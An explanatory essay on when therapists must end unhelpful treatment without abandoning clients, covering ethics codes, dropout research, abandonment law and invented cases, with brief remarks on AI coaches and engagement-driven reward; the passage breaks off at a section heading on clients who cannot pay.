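# Ending therapy when it stops helping, and avoiding client dependence

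## How therapy ends and what dependence means

People expect psychotherapy and counselling to end. A client meets regularly with a trained professional to work on a problem such as depression, panic or grief. Therapists call the end of these meetings termination, whoever decides on it. Professional ethics codes require therapists to stop treatment that no longer helps, but forbid them to abandon a client who still needs care. Some codes also require them to build up the client's independence during treatment. These duties can conflict. They are also relevant to chatbots, which many people now use for the same problems. Chatbots hold no professional licence, and their makers may earn more the longer people keep using them.

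Courses of therapy vary widely in length. In NHS Talking Therapies, the English public programme for anxiety and depression, people who completed a course had an average of 8.6 sessions, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). Other clients, particularly those with severe or chronic conditions, stay indefinitely. *Termination of psychotherapy* (Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran, 2025), a review of 67 studies, lists recurring life crises, reliance on therapy and attachment to the therapeutic relationship as reasons for staying.

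### The ways therapy ends

Most therapists hope therapy will end because the client has reached the goals the two of them set. It may also end when an agreed number of sessions runs out. In *Termination and Abandonment*, Barnett and Coffman (2015) class both as endings by mutual agreement and distinguish them from endings that one side starts. A therapist may stop because the treatment is doing harm, the client's needs now exceed the therapist's competence, or the client has made threats. A client may dislike the therapist, want to try things alone, or just not turn up again. Outside events also end many courses of therapy, such as the loss of a job or insurance, a house move, or the end of a trainee therapist's placement.

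Services often record endings more crudely. The CORE System Trust's *End of Therapy Form V.2* (2020) lists options for planned endings, including those fixed from the outset and those agreed during therapy. Its options for unplanned endings include a crisis, loss of contact, and the client not wishing to continue.

Therapists and clients often disagree about why therapy ended. In a study by Hunsley and colleagues, cited by Rabinowitz and colleagues, 44% of clients said therapy ended because they had achieved their goals, while therapists gave that reason in 25.8% of cases. Studies also differ on who ends therapy. In research by Bhatia and Gelso, 66.1% of endings were mutual, 24.5% were due to external factors, 6.9% were initiated by the client and 1.3% by the therapist, while other studies put client-initiated endings at 59% to 67%. The 1.3% figure is low given that the codes require therapists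 to end treatment that has stopped working. Most clients may leave before this duty applies, or therapists may let unhelpful treatment continue.

Abandonment is wrongly ending or neglecting care in a way that puts a client who still needs help at risk. The glossary of the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* similarly defines it as an "inappropriate ending or arbitrary termination" that endangers the client. Neglect counts because a therapist can abandon a client without ending therapy, for instance by going on holiday without arranging for a colleague to cover. In *6 Strategies for Ethical Termination of Psychotherapy*, Barnett (2016) does not consider a client abandoned if the client drops out, or if the therapist ends treatment after discussion, with notice and referrals.

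Most endings in therapy are less final than the word "termination" suggests. Cognitive behavioural therapists typically space out the last sessions, from fortnightly to monthly and then quarterly. In one study that Rabinowitz and colleagues cite, two-thirds of clients contacted their therapist again within three years.

### How many clients drop out

Dropout loosely means that a client stops coming before the treatment has run its course. A much-cited estimate of 19.7% comes from *Premature discontinuation in adult psychotherapy* (Swift and Greenberg, 2012), which pooled 669 studies covering 83,834 clients. A 1993 review of 125 studies had found 47%. Therapists may have become better at keeping clients between the two reviews, but some of the gap could come from different definitions of dropout, because Swift and Greenberg found that the rate varied with the definition a study used.

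Researchers have never agreed on a definition of dropout. *The one that got away*, a study of therapists whose patients suddenly stop coming, lists four methods of identifying it: the therapist's own judgement, a missed final appointment, attendance below a set number of sessions, and failure to return after the intake interview. A client who leaves after four of twelve planned sessions, telling the therapist they feel well, might count as a success by the first method and a dropout by the third.

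Recent dropout figures for trials are a little lower than Swift and Greenberg's. A review in *JAMA Psychiatry* in November 2025 put dropout at about 17% in trials of face-to-face psychotherapy, as quoted in ConsultantLive's *Mental health apps gain high uptake struggle adherence retention*. Ordinary services seem to lose more people. Seungbin Oh and colleagues followed 12,988 clients of a US digital mental health network and found that 27.8% left before completing three sessions, according to HealthDay's *Therapists well being tied to client dropout rates* (2026). For the English NHS programme, *Client predictors of therapy dropout in a primary care setting* cites an unpublished meta-analysis with an average of 31%. Some groups also leave more often. HealthDay's *One in four military personnel drop out of PTSD treatments* (2025) reports a rate of 25.6% across 232 treatments for post-traumatic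 stress disorder. A reasonable current estimate is under one in five in trials and between a quarter and a third in everyday services. The estimate for everyday services is less certain because it rests on fewer sources and on definitions that do not match.

In the NHS programme, the completion rate depends heavily on how a course of therapy is defined. Parylo, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *Adherence to NHS Talking Therapies* that 55% of people who started treatment in 2024-25 completed a course. The programme counts two sessions as a course, but a typical patient needs at least five to reach reliable recovery, meaning that symptoms fall below the clinical threshold by more than chance would explain. The 55% therefore includes people who gave up in despair after the second session and excludes people who got what they needed from a single session.

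Clients who drop out of therapy may still have improved. Parylo and colleagues list feeling better among the common reasons for dropping out, alongside inconvenient appointments and a breakdown in the relationship with the therapist. In *Treatment as usual psychological therapy for complex post-traumatic stress disorder*, clinicians in NHS Scotland described how 139 cases had ended. They judged that 24 of the 39 clients who stopped with the work incomplete had improved, and that 9 of the 79 who completed therapy had got worse. These are the clinicians' own impressions, but they suggest that how therapy ends is not a reliable guide to whether it helped.

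### What an ethics code is

An ethics code is a set of rules that a professional association writes for its members. Psychologists who join the American Psychological Association (APA) commit themselves to its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), and not knowing a rule is no defence. The APA can sanction members who break the code, and can expel them. State licensing boards can also adopt the code and impose their own penalties on both members and non-members. A breach does not by itself make a psychologist liable in court.

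The code opens with general principles, which are aspirations. For example, psychologists strive to benefit the people they work with, and they respect people's right to self-determination. The association states that nobody should face sanctions for falling short of a principle. The numbered standards that follow are enforceable, including Standard 10.10 on terminating therapy. A sentence about the client's independence is therefore only advice unless it appears among the standards, where it can be grounds for a complaint. The standards still leave room for judgement, because many use the word "reasonable", which the association defines as the prevailing professional judgement of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances.

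The APA has been revising this code, and the American Counseling Association has been revising the counsellors' code. The APA's December 2024 draft, also titled *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), keeps the split between principles and standards and adds artificial intelligence to the areas of work it covers. The programme for the APA's August 2026 convention, *Ethics Committee Presents*, still referred to a "current draft". The American Counseling Association announced that the final version of its revised *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) would appear in autumn 2026.

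Coaches, who help people work towards goals but do not treat illness, have their own codes. One is EMCC Global's *Global Code of Ethics* (2026), which 11 professional bodies have signed. A coach who belongs to none of these bodies has not agreed to follow it, and software cannot join them. The APA's draft would cover a psychologist who helps build a therapy chatbot, but the chatbot itself has no membership or licence that could be revoked.

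### Three things people call dependence

In everyday speech, dependence can mean needing help with a task, as many people need an accountant at tax time. It can also mean needing a particular person to stay emotionally steady, as when someone rings a sister after a bad day or gets through the week because Thursday's session is coming. The first is task reliance and the second is emotional reliance. Most close relationships contain some emotional reliance, and neither kind is necessarily harmful.

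Dependence in the strict sense is relying on a helper in a way that makes a person less able, or less willing, to manage without that helper. A man with a lifelong memory disorder who needs daily reminders is not dependent in this sense, because the reminders have not reduced what he could otherwise do. Since dependence is a causal claim, showing it requires comparing how well a person manages now to how well they would have managed without the helper, or with one who worked differently. That comparison is often hard to make. A person can also become less willing without becoming less able, for example by keeping a skill in full but no longer daring to use it.

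An invented case shows why heavy use and fondness are poor guides to dependence. Ines stops driving after a crash. She sees a therapist twice a week for three months and practises on quiet roads between sessions. She grows attached to the therapist and is miserable when the therapist is away in August, but she still drives to work all month. Meanwhile, she has started ringing her brother before any motorway journey. The calls come about once a fortnight, last two minutes and mostly irritate them both. In the spring she would take the motorway without asking anyone, but by autumn she stays at home if he does not pick up.

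Ines sees her therapist more often than any other helper and likes the therapist best, but she can manage without the therapist. She depends on her brother. Her unaided functioning, meaning how well she copes when a helper is unavailable, shows this. Counting sessions or asking whom she would miss would not. Real cases are less clear-cut. Frequent use and strong attachment may well make dependence more likely, but we need evidence to know whether they do, and the definitions should not assume an answer.

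### AI coaches, AI companions and reward

An AI coach is a chatbot meant to help someone reach goals or practise skills, such as sleeping better or rehearsing a difficult conversation. An AI companion is a chatbot designed for an ongoing social or romantic relationship. The person talking to either one is a user rather than a client, because "client" implies a human professional who has taken on duties. If an AI coach works, the user should eventually need it less, at least for the original goal, whereas a companion has no such end point. The same general-purpose chatbot can fill both roles, so the labels often describe how someone is using a chatbot better than they describe the product itself.

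Emotional reliance on either can harden into what researchers call emotional overreliance, when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy.

Engagement is how often, how long and for how many months people use a service. Companies can measure it easily because their servers log every visit. But judging Ines by her engagement would have been misleading, because it was high with her therapist and low with her brother. High engagement isn't necessarily a bad sign. Parylo and colleagues want NHS services to keep more patients coming because people who attend more sessions tend to do better (though people who are getting better may also be more willing to attend).

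How companies train chatbots also matters here. A chatbot's underlying model first learns to produce text by predicting the next word across an enormous body of writing. Developers then shape how it answers, commonly by having people compare or rate replies and training a second model to predict those ratings. The second model can score far more replies than people could read, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring ones. This score, called the reward, reflects what the raters could judge, which is usually one reply or a short conversation. It does not reflect whether a user like Ines is back on the motorway six months later unless somebody measures that and includes it.

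## The view that help must stop when it no longer helps

Therapists have a duty to notice whether a client is improving and to end therapy if not. Defenders of this duty argue that clients give up money, time and often some peace of mind in order to get better, so a therapist has no good reason to keep asking for those sacrifices once no further improvement is expected. Barnett holds that therapists may owe it to clients to end treatment that is not helping, just as they owe it to them to step aside when a problem is beyond their competence. Most of the disagreement about this duty arises because it applies even when the client wants to continue.

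### The psychologists' standard

Under Standard 10.10(a) of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists end therapy once it becomes "reasonably clear" that the client no longer needs it, "is not likely to benefit", or "is being harmed by continued service". Under part (b), they "may" end it if the client, or someone the client has a relationship with, threatens or endangers them. Part (a) has no "may", so ending therapy that doesn't help is an obligation. Part (c) adds pretermination counseling, in which the psychologist discusses the ending with the client beforehand.

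Therapy has usually succeeded when the client no longer needs it. The standard concerns only the need for therapy. A widower whose panic attacks have stopped may still be lonely, but that does not mean he needs a psychologist. The code does not define need, so a strict reader would go by the goals that client and therapist set at the start, while a looser one would count a wish to understand oneself better as a need.

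To judge that a client is "not likely to benefit," a psychologist has to predict how the client will respond to further treatment. Past progress is evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. A client who improved steadily for six months may have gained all they will from this treatment, while one who hasn't improved after five sessions may be partway through a treatment that usually takes twelve. The standard also leaves open whether staying stable counts as a benefit. A psychologist who sees a client with recurring depression once a month, to catch the next episode early, could reasonably argue that it does.

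The harm condition applies only when the therapy itself causes the harm. If a client gets worse after losing her job, that does not by itself mean her sessions are harming her. A man with a fear of lifts who spends a miserable afternoon riding in one with his therapist is not being harmed either, if the exercise is likely to help him.

"Reasonably clear" is measured by the profession's prevailing judgement, applied to the knowledge the psychologist "had or should have had" at the time. A psychologist who never checked on progress therefore cannot plead ignorance. The client's own opinion is evidence, sometimes the best available, but it isn't decisive. The threshold also protects therapists, because a psychologist who is honestly unsure may continue treatment.

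The ending should not surprise the client either. Standard 10.01 requires psychologists to tell clients about the "anticipated course of therapy" as early as is feasible.

### From one condition to three

The American Psychological Association published its first ethics code in 1953, drafting it from members' descriptions of ethical decisions they had faced. By the 1981 edition, the code required psychologists to end a clinical relationship when it was reasonably clear that the client was not benefiting. The 1992 edition extended this requirement to clients who no longer needed the service or were being harmed by it. In 2002, the association changed "is not benefiting" to "is not likely to benefit", which shifted the focus from results so far to future benefit.

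Some state law keeps the older, shorter form. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Professional interactions with clients*, a psychologist "shall terminate" when it is reasonably clear that the client is not benefiting, and must then offer to help find assistance elsewhere. A neighbouring clause forbids treatment that the client's condition does not warrant. It covers, at least in part, recovered clients whom the first rule might miss because they enjoy their sessions and could claim to benefit from them.

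### What the APA's draft would change

The December 2024 draft from the American Psychological Association moves the duty to Standard 9.10 and widens it from therapy to "services". The draft uses that word for nearly all professional work psychologists offer the public, including assessments and work for organisations. A psychologist advising a company would have to stop when the advice was no longer likely to help.

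The draft also replaces "is being harmed" with "may be harmed". There is a good case for this, because under the present wording a psychologist who foresees harm has to rely on the other conditions until the harm begins. But almost any treatment may harm someone, and a psychologist who took the new wording literally could treat almost nobody. The sensible reading is that the risk has to outweigh the likely benefit. The draft's principle on avoiding harm supports this reading, because it describes an obligation to weigh benefits against risks.

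That principle also defines harm as an "intentional or unintentional act of maltreatment" and excludes "perceived negative outcomes" of a psychologist's professional decisions. If this definition applies to Standard 9.10, a client who gets worse under a competent and well-meant treatment might not count as harmed. The definition would then narrow the condition that the new verb widens. An ethics committee could ignore the definition because it appears among the unenforceable principles, but it would be better for the drafters to clarify whether it applies to the standard.

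Two other changes have less to do with harm. Under 9.10, psychologists could end services "before it is indicated", provided they first offer consultation or referrals. Standard 10.10 contains no such general permission. The requirement to offer consultation or referrals also applies only to these early endings, whereas 10.10 calls for pretermination counseling before endings of every kind. If a psychologist stopped because the client was unlikely to benefit, nothing in 9.10 itself would call for discussing it first.

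Standard 9.01 of the draft also bars methods that the profession has established to be harmful or ineffective. That rule covers methods in general, whereas the duty to terminate concerns one client, because a treatment with excellent trial results can still fail to help a particular person.

The draft code is not yet in force. In August 2025, the task force revising the code reported that it had received more than 2,650 comments on the draft and that 66 groups had written in (Society of Addiction Psychology, 2025). It expected to finish reviewing the comments by early 2026 and then publish another draft for comment. The American Psychological Association was still presenting a draft at its August 2026 convention, so the phrase "may be harmed" may not appear in the final code. Even if it does, the association judges complaints by the version in effect when the conduct occurred, so psychologists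 who are letting a treatment continue without direction today will be judged under Standard 10.10.

### The counsellors' version

Counsellors work under nearly the same rule. Section A.11 of the American Counseling Association's 2014 code has the same three conditions, but uses "reasonably apparent" where the psychologists' code uses "reasonably clear", a difference that seems unlikely to affect the outcome of a complaint.

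Parts of the rest of section A.11 are firmer than anything in Standard 10.10. Counsellors who lack the competence to help a client must suggest someone who has it, and must end the relationship even if the client turns down the suggestions. Counsellors may also stop when a client does not pay the agreed fees. Elsewhere in the code, counsellors and clients "regularly review" the counselling plan to see whether it is still working, so a counsellor who follows the code should notice a lack of progress during these reviews.

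The draft of the successor code, which the American Counseling Association released for comment in 2026, keeps the three conditions unchanged but drops the word "regularly" from the clause on reviewing plans. This may be only an editorial change, but counselors can't fulfill a duty to stop when help stops working unless they keep checking whether it works, and the draft slightly weakens that expectation.

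Few counsellors seem to have looked closely at the draft code. PCA's *Provide your Feedback on the New Ethics Code by 4/24!* (2026), an appeal from one counsellors' association to its members, reported that 80 people had engaged with the draft by the time of the national conference. The American Counseling Association later withdrew the draft from view while its task force worked through the comments and prepared the final text, due in autumn 2026. The 2014 code applies until a new one takes effect. The final text will probably keep the three conditions unchanged, since the draft kept them word for word and drew so little comment.

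### One missing word

Marriage and family therapists are a separate licensed profession in the United States. Their professional body, the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT), sets a condition for continuing therapy rather than for ending it. Under the code it adopted (AAMFT, 2015), therapists continue a therapeutic relationship "only so long as" it is reasonably clear that clients are benefiting.

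This rule resembles the psychologists' rule but handles doubt differently. A psychologist must stop once it is clear that therapy is not likely to help, whereas a family therapist must stop once it is no longer clear that therapy is helping. Suppose a couple has had ten sessions, they argue about as often as before, and the therapist cannot tell whether something less visible is changing. A psychologist may continue, but a literal reading of the family therapists' rule would require stopping. Nobody can apply the rule quite that literally, because benefit is rarely clear by the second week of therapy, but it does put the burden of proof on the therapist who wants to continue.

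South Carolina's regulations contain a similar sentence, but without the word "only". Under the South Carolina Department of Labor, Licensing and Regulation's *Code of Ethics for Marriage and Family Therapists*, therapists "shall continue therapeutic relationships so long as" clients are clearly benefiting. This sentence requires therapists to keep seeing clients who are benefiting, but it doesn't limit how long therapy may go on or give any instruction about clients who are not benefiting.

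| Rule | Benefit is clear | Benefit is in doubt | Lack of benefit is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists, Standard 10.10 | May continue, if the client still needs therapy | May continue | Must stop |
| Family therapists, 2015 code | May continue | Must stop | Must stop |
| Family therapists, South Carolina | Must continue | No instruction | No instruction |

The regulation dates from 2001 and was last revised in 2006. Its drafters may have meant to impose a duty to continue, or someone may have left out a word by mistake. Other clauses soften the effect. Therapists in South Carolina must not use their professional relationships to further their own interests, which would rule out keeping a client purely for the fees. They must also help a client find another therapist if they are "unable or unwilling, for appropriate reasons" to continue.

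According to a notice from the same department, *Code of Ethics-Licensed Marriage & Family Therapists*, the state's licensing board uses AAMFT's code to resolve ambiguities in its own rules, but its own rules prevail in any conflict. The two sentences don't really conflict, since a therapist could obey both by continuing exactly as long as the benefit is clear. But South Carolina's sentence isn't ambiguous either, so the board's approach doesn't quite work here. The sentence just doesn't cover the client who has stopped improving, and a therapist facing a complaint could fairly point that out.

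Revising a national code does not automatically change state rules. AAMFT (2026) brought a revised code into force on 1 January 2026, but Illinois Administrative Code's *Title 68* (2024) adopts the January 2015 code "with no later amendments or editions", so the older sentence still binds family therapists there. These codes differ on whether therapy should stop or continue by default when its benefit is unclear. Anyone writing a stopping rule for an AI coach would face the same choice, since much of the time nobody will know whether the user is benefiting.

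### Why therapists accept the duty

The simplest reason to stop is that continuing may harm the client. Some clients get worse in therapy. The Scottish clinicians judged that this had happened in 9 of their 79 completed cases, although that does not show that the therapy was to blame. A therapy that does nothing can also do harm indirectly. The client is probably not trying anything else while it lasts, and after a year she may conclude that she is beyond help when only one method has failed.

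Weekly sessions at $150 also cost the client about $7,000 a year, and attending often means leaving work early or paying for childcare. In a public service the client pays nothing, but someone on the waiting list has to wait longer.

A less obvious argument for stopping rests on honesty. When a therapist books another appointment, the client can reasonably assume that the therapist expects it to be worth attending. A therapist who has privately given up but books one anyway leaves the client with a false belief. The APA's principle on integrity commits psychologists to honesty and to avoiding "unwise or unclear commitments", and open-ended therapy with no expected result seems to be both unwise and unclear. But honesty alone only requires the therapist to tell the client, not to end the therapy.

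The conflict of interest does more to explain why the codes contain a rule instead of leaving the matter to good judgement. Barnett and Coffman base the duties around termination on the therapist's fiduciary responsibility, the obligation of someone entrusted with another person's interests to put those interests first. Clients usually can't tell whether slow progress is normal. The therapist is better placed to know, but earns more if therapy continues. Under the APA's principles, psychologists should therefore guard against financial factors that might lead them to misuse their influence. Therapists can have other reasons to continue, too. A salaried therapist might well prefer an easy hour with a familiar client to a first session with a stranger in crisis.

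The Virginia Administrative Code's *Standards of practice* requires family therapists to be able to justify every service as necessary and appropriate. When it becomes clear that a client is not benefiting, they must also document the need to end the relationship and the steps they took to end it. Therapists must therefore write down a reason that someone else might read, although the conflict of interest remains.

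Therapists who act on the duty to end unhelpful treatment risk a complaint. The American Board of Professional Psychology's *Time to Say Goodbye* includes lack of progress among the reasons for a psychologist to end treatment, and reports that clients' most common complaint about such endings is abandonment. A client who isn't improving but likes the therapist has little reason to complain, so a therapist thinking only of self-protection would continue the treatment. This may be part of why therapists started so few of the endings in Bhatia and Gelso's research.

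### A contented client with nothing left to work on

An invented case tests the duty. Marian, a 61-year-old surveyor, went to a psychologist after her divorce because she could not sleep and had started having panic attacks in supermarkets. By March both problems had gone. It is now November, and she still comes every Thursday. At $150 a session, she has spent about $5,000 since she recovered. The psychologist's notes since June cover a row about parking, her grandson's teeth and a holiday in Crete. When he asks what she would like to work on, she jokes about keeping him in business. She says the session is the nicest hour of her week.

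The sessions are not harming Marian, unless their cost counts as harm. Whether she is likely to benefit depends on whether enjoyment counts as a benefit. If it does, no contented client will ever meet the condition of being unlikely to benefit, and that condition loses most of its force. Defenders of the duty therefore have good reason to require more than enjoyment, such as a change that lasts after the session ends. Marian plainly meets the condition of no longer needing therapy, because she came for help with sleep and panic and now has trouble with neither.

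It is less certain that this is "reasonably clear" in the APA's sense. The association's definition refers to psychologists "engaged in similar activities", so the answer can vary with the kind of therapy. A cognitive behavioural therapist would probably have raised the subject in April. A psychoanalyst, for whom open-ended exploration is much of the work, might think Marian had barely started. The standard is therefore flexible enough to cover a divided profession, but it also lets a school of therapy set its own limit.

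Whatever his training, the psychologist should tell Marian that he thinks she has done what she came to do, rather than simply cancel next Thursday, and ask what she would want to be different by the spring. She might say that her mother is dying and that she keeps finding excuses not to visit, which would be a good reason to continue. But he shouldn't search for a problem, since a professional who looks hard enough can find one in most people. If nothing comes up, he could suggest meeting fortnightly for a while and then agree a last date with her. He can judge whether she still needs help by whether she starts sleeping badly between sessions or spends the free Thursdays at the cinema.

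### May a satisfied adult buy what she likes?

Marian could object that she is a competent adult spending her own money on something legal that she enjoys. Nobody makes a piano teacher dismiss a pupil who has no ambition to improve, or a masseur turn away a customer whose back has stopped hurting. The codes also appear to support her. Under the counsellors' code, clients are free to choose whether to "remain in a counseling relationship", and one of the APA's principles commits psychologists to respecting self-determination. Sending her away for her own good looks like the kind of paternalism that therapists are taught to avoid.

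A defender of the duty can first answer that Marian's freedom to remain in therapy doesn't entitle her to be kept on. It protects her from pressure to stay, or to accept treatment she doesn't want, but she can't use it to require a service that the professional thinks is pointless. Doctors refuse antibiotics to patients with colds on the same grounds. The counsellors' code also forbids techniques that substantial evidence suggests are harmful, "even if such services are requested". This shows that a client's consent has limits, but not that Marian has reached one, because the clause is about harm and her pleasant Thursdays are not harming her.

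A better answer is that Marian may misunderstand what she is buying. The piano pupil knows she isn't improving, but Marian may assume that she must still need therapy because a licensed psychologist keeps seeing her. She may even credit the sessions with keeping the panic away. Her choice is informed only if he tells her otherwise. If an insurer is paying, the objection fails outright, because the insurer has agreed to fund treatment, not company. Her satisfaction is also an unreliable guide, because the psychologist profits from it and has spent two years earning her trust, although many good hairdressers also profit from the trust they build with clients.

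Suppose Marian pays for herself, her therapist has told her plainly that the treatment is finished, and she still wants to come. The case for stopping is much weaker here than in the other examples. It rests on the word "need" in Standard 10.10 and on a general argument for strict rules. If therapists could make exceptions for fully informed, contented, self-funding clients, they would decide for themselves who qualified, and they would have an interest in finding many who did. That seems a good enough reason for the profession to keep the rule strict, while admitting that it will sometimes deprive someone like Marian of sessions that do her no harm. It does not show that she is wrong to want them. If she comes for the conversation, it might be kind for a psychologist to help her find some elsewhere before the last session.

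## The view that a client must not be left without care

A therapist may be right that a treatment isn't working, but stopping it can leave the client in danger, because the client still has the original problem and has lost the professional who knew most about it. Therapists' ethics codes therefore ban abandonment. A therapist may end therapy, but must do so in a way that gives the client a fair chance of finding help elsewhere.

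### What the codes forbid

Under the American Counseling Association's 2014 code, counsellors "do not abandon or neglect clients" and help arrange for treatment to continue during holidays and illness, and after termination. *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Clients*, part of the National Association of Social Workers' code, sets out a fuller rule for American social workers. They should take "reasonable steps" to avoid abandoning clients who still need services, and should withdraw suddenly only in unusual circumstances. They should tell clients promptly when they expect services to end or be interrupted, and should not end services in order to start a social, financial or sexual relationship with the client.

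The psychologists' code includes the same protection in several standards. Standard 10.10(c) calls for psychologists to provide pretermination counseling and suggest other providers where appropriate, unless the actions of the client or whoever pays for the therapy prevent this. Barnett and Coffman explain that other standards require psychologists to plan in advance for their own illness, retirement or death, and to settle in their employment contracts what will happen to clients if the job ends.

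Ontario's regulator of psychotherapists, CRPO, judges an ending by the therapist's reasons, the client's condition, whether other services are available and whether the client had a chance to arrange them. The test therefore includes the local supply of therapists, which is not an explicit factor in the American codes. CRPO also bars therapists from dropping clients because they dislike them or disagree with their politics, and from claiming to lack competence when the real reason is something else.

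### When an ending becomes abandonment in law

American courts define abandonment more narrowly than most clients would. According to *Psychiatric Abandonment?*, a guide from PRMS, an insurer of psychiatrists, a patient has a claim only by showing that the doctor ended the relationship unilaterally, that the doctor failed to give reasonable notice or failed to provide adequate alternative care, and that the patient needed continuing attention at the time.

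The client must also have suffered harm. Felton and Polowy (2015), in *Termination*, a guide for social workers, add that the harm must result directly from the abandonment and be serious enough for compensation. Clients must also show that they did not cause the ending themselves, for instance by missing appointments or leaving bills unpaid. Under these tests, a lot of bad behaviour gives clients no grounds to sue. If a therapist dismisses a client by text message and the client finds a better therapist the following week, the first therapist may have broken an ethics code, but the client may have no case.

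Therapists don't need a client's permission to end therapy. Barnett and Coffman cite *Capps v. Valk*, a 1962 Kansas case in which the court tied liability to leaving a patient without "notice and opportunity to procure the services of another" professional. If the therapist provides both, ending therapy over the client's objection is not abandonment.

It is harder to say how much help with finding the next provider is enough. *Psychiatric Abandonment*, a 2001 article in Psychiatric Times, describes the case of Myron Liptzin, a psychiatrist who saw a University of North Carolina student, Wendell Williamson, six times before retiring. Liptzin told Williamson to see another psychiatrist on the staff, but did not refer him to a particular one or make sure he had an appointment. Eight months after their last session, Williamson, who had stopped taking his medication, shot and killed two people.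 A trial court found Liptzin negligent. An appeal court ordered a verdict in his favour in December 2000, but a cautious therapist would still book the client's appointment with the next provider.

### An orderly ending, step by step

Therapists start preparing clients in the first session by explaining how treatment might end and who will cover their absences. *Risk Management*, a guide from The Trust, which insures psychologists, recommends describing the first two or three sessions as an assessment by both sides. A client who hears in week three that the therapist is a poor match is then less likely to feel rejected.

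If a therapist later concludes that treatment should end and the client disagrees, The Trust advises consulting a colleague before raising the subject. The therapist then explains the reason and reviews with the client what has changed since treatment began. This conversation goes better with written goals and a record of progress, which Barnett and Coffman recommend keeping partly for clients who have met every goal and still don't want to leave.

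The next step is to give notice, which for doctors is usually thirty days. StatPearls, an online medical reference, extends this to as much as 90 days when the patient has no other provider within a reasonable drive. The codes for counsellors, social workers and psychologists don't specify a number of days, and The Trust suggests fitting the closing sessions to the length and complexity of the treatment. Thirty days allows about four weekly sessions, which is probably plenty after two months of treatment and too few after six years.

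Before therapy ends, the therapist can space out the sessions, or schedule a trial break so the client can find out what life without therapy is like and then discuss it. But Psychiatric Times warns psychiatrists not to propose or accept infrequent appointments for a seriously ill patient, because the patient would appear to be in treatment without getting enough of it.

Clients who still need treatment should leave with the names of people who can provide it. Felton and Polowy say the usual minimum is three names, with addresses and phone numbers. But someone with severe depression may not call any of them, so The Trust suggests a joint call or session with the new provider in some cases. With the client's consent, the old therapist passes on the relevant records.

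If the client attempts suicide after the therapist has announced the ending, The Trust expects the therapist to see the client through the crisis before returning to the plan to end therapy.

Felton and Polowy advise holding the last session face to face and following it with a personal letter that gives the date, the reason for ending and any recommendation for further treatment. The letter helps the client and protects the therapist by establishing when the therapist's responsibility ended. If a client stops coming without explanation, the therapist can write to recommend further treatment and set a date by which the client must reply or be considered to have left therapy.

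Finally, the client needs to know whether she can come back. Barnett and Coffman want therapists to tell clients that they may get in touch after therapy ends if new difficulties arise. For clients who keep phoning after the ending, the Trust advises a compassionate but firm limit. A therapist can do both by telling the client that she may book a new appointment, but that he will no longer answer messages between appointments.

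### What therapists do at endings

Experienced therapists seem to agree on most of this. For *Do all therapists do that when saying goodbye?* (2017), Norcross and colleagues gave an 80-item survey about endings to 65 experts from six schools of therapy, including psychoanalysts and cognitive behavioural therapists. According to the researchers' summary for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, the experts endorsed eight groups of tasks, such as explicitly preparing for the ending, discussing the risk of relapse, planning how the client will use new skills, and crediting the client for the gains. They also favoured discussing feelings about the relationship, including negative ones.

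The survey covered successful therapy, so it is a poor guide to what therapists do when treatment has failed and the client still needs help. The experts were also reporting their own practice, and according to another article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, clients feel that the ending was not properly discussed, especially in open-ended therapy. Trainees get little practice at planned endings, because more of their clients drop out and they hand over the rest when they change placements.

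It is also unclear how much a good ending matters. In *The Termination Phase*, a study of therapists' views, therapists who reported a stronger working alliance in the final phase also reported better overall outcomes. But therapists probably remember the final phase more warmly when the client has recovered, which could explain the link. According to the Society's article, the effects of friendly as opposed to hostile endings were still unknown for lack of research. The steps above therefore rest mainly on professional judgement and fear of lawsuits, although a month's notice is very likely better than none.

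### How the two duties fit together

Therapists can usually stop treatment that isn't helping without abandoning the client, because the duty to stop applies to their own treatment and the ban on abandonment is met if the client gets the care they need from someone else. NASW puts the two duties in adjacent clauses, and elsewhere tells social workers to refer a client when their work together is not making reasonable progress and the client needs other services. A social worker who has spent five months failing to reduce a client's compulsive hand-washing can meet both duties by finding the client a specialist in compulsions.

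Therapists can also break both the duty to end treatment that isn't helping and the duty not to abandon a client, by continuing a useless treatment for years and then dropping the client within a week. Psychiatric Times calls staying with a failed treatment the "flip side to abandonment" and cites a Tennessee case, *Ison v. McFall*, in which the court described a duty to end ineffective or dangerous treatment. It also describes the case of Osheroff, a doctor with major depression. He spent months in psychodynamic treatment at Chestnut Lodge without benefit, then improved rapidly once other psychiatrists gave him antidepressants. He sued the Lodge, which settled out of court. Discharging him without a referral would not have helped him either, because he needed a different treatment.

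The duties conflict when there is nobody to refer the client to. Suppose Owen, a 52-year-old farm mechanic, has been seeing the only psychologist in his county for depression. His questionnaire scores have not changed in 14 months. He thinks about suicide most weeks, though he has never made a plan. The next nearest therapist is two hours away and has a waiting list. In March his insurer stops paying.

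#### The client is at risk

Felton and Polowy advise against ending treatment with a client in crisis and prefer to postpone the ending until someone has taken steps to deal with the crisis. That works when the crisis is short. Owen's risk has lasted more than a year, and telling him that therapy will end could increase it. If his psychologist waits until he is safe, a treatment that isn't working may never end.

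It would be better to separate treating Owen's depression from monitoring his safety. The psychologist could tell him that this therapy has not worked and will stop, but that they will keep meeting briefly each week until someone else is looking after him. These meetings can achieve their purpose, so they don't obviously breach the duty to stop. But a therapist could relabel almost any stalled therapy as safety monitoring, so the psychologist should set a review date and ask a colleague to check the reasoning.

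#### There is no other provider

PRMS holds that a psychiatrist who has given notice and tried to help find alternatives need not continue treatment indefinitely if the search fails. This is fair to the psychiatrist, who did not cause the local shortage. CRPO's test gives more weight to the client's lack of options, so a therapist in Owen's county would find it harder to justify leaving under it.

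The shortage also affects what should count as a benefit. In a city, Owen's psychologist should compare the sessions with what another therapist could offer, and they would look poor. In his county, the realistic alternative for now may be no therapy. If Owen would get worse without the sessions, they are helping him even though his scores are flat. If he would be much the same, he loses little when they end and might use the time to try medication. Remote therapy may be another option, unless his broadband is bad or he refuses to meet by video.

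#### The client cannot pay

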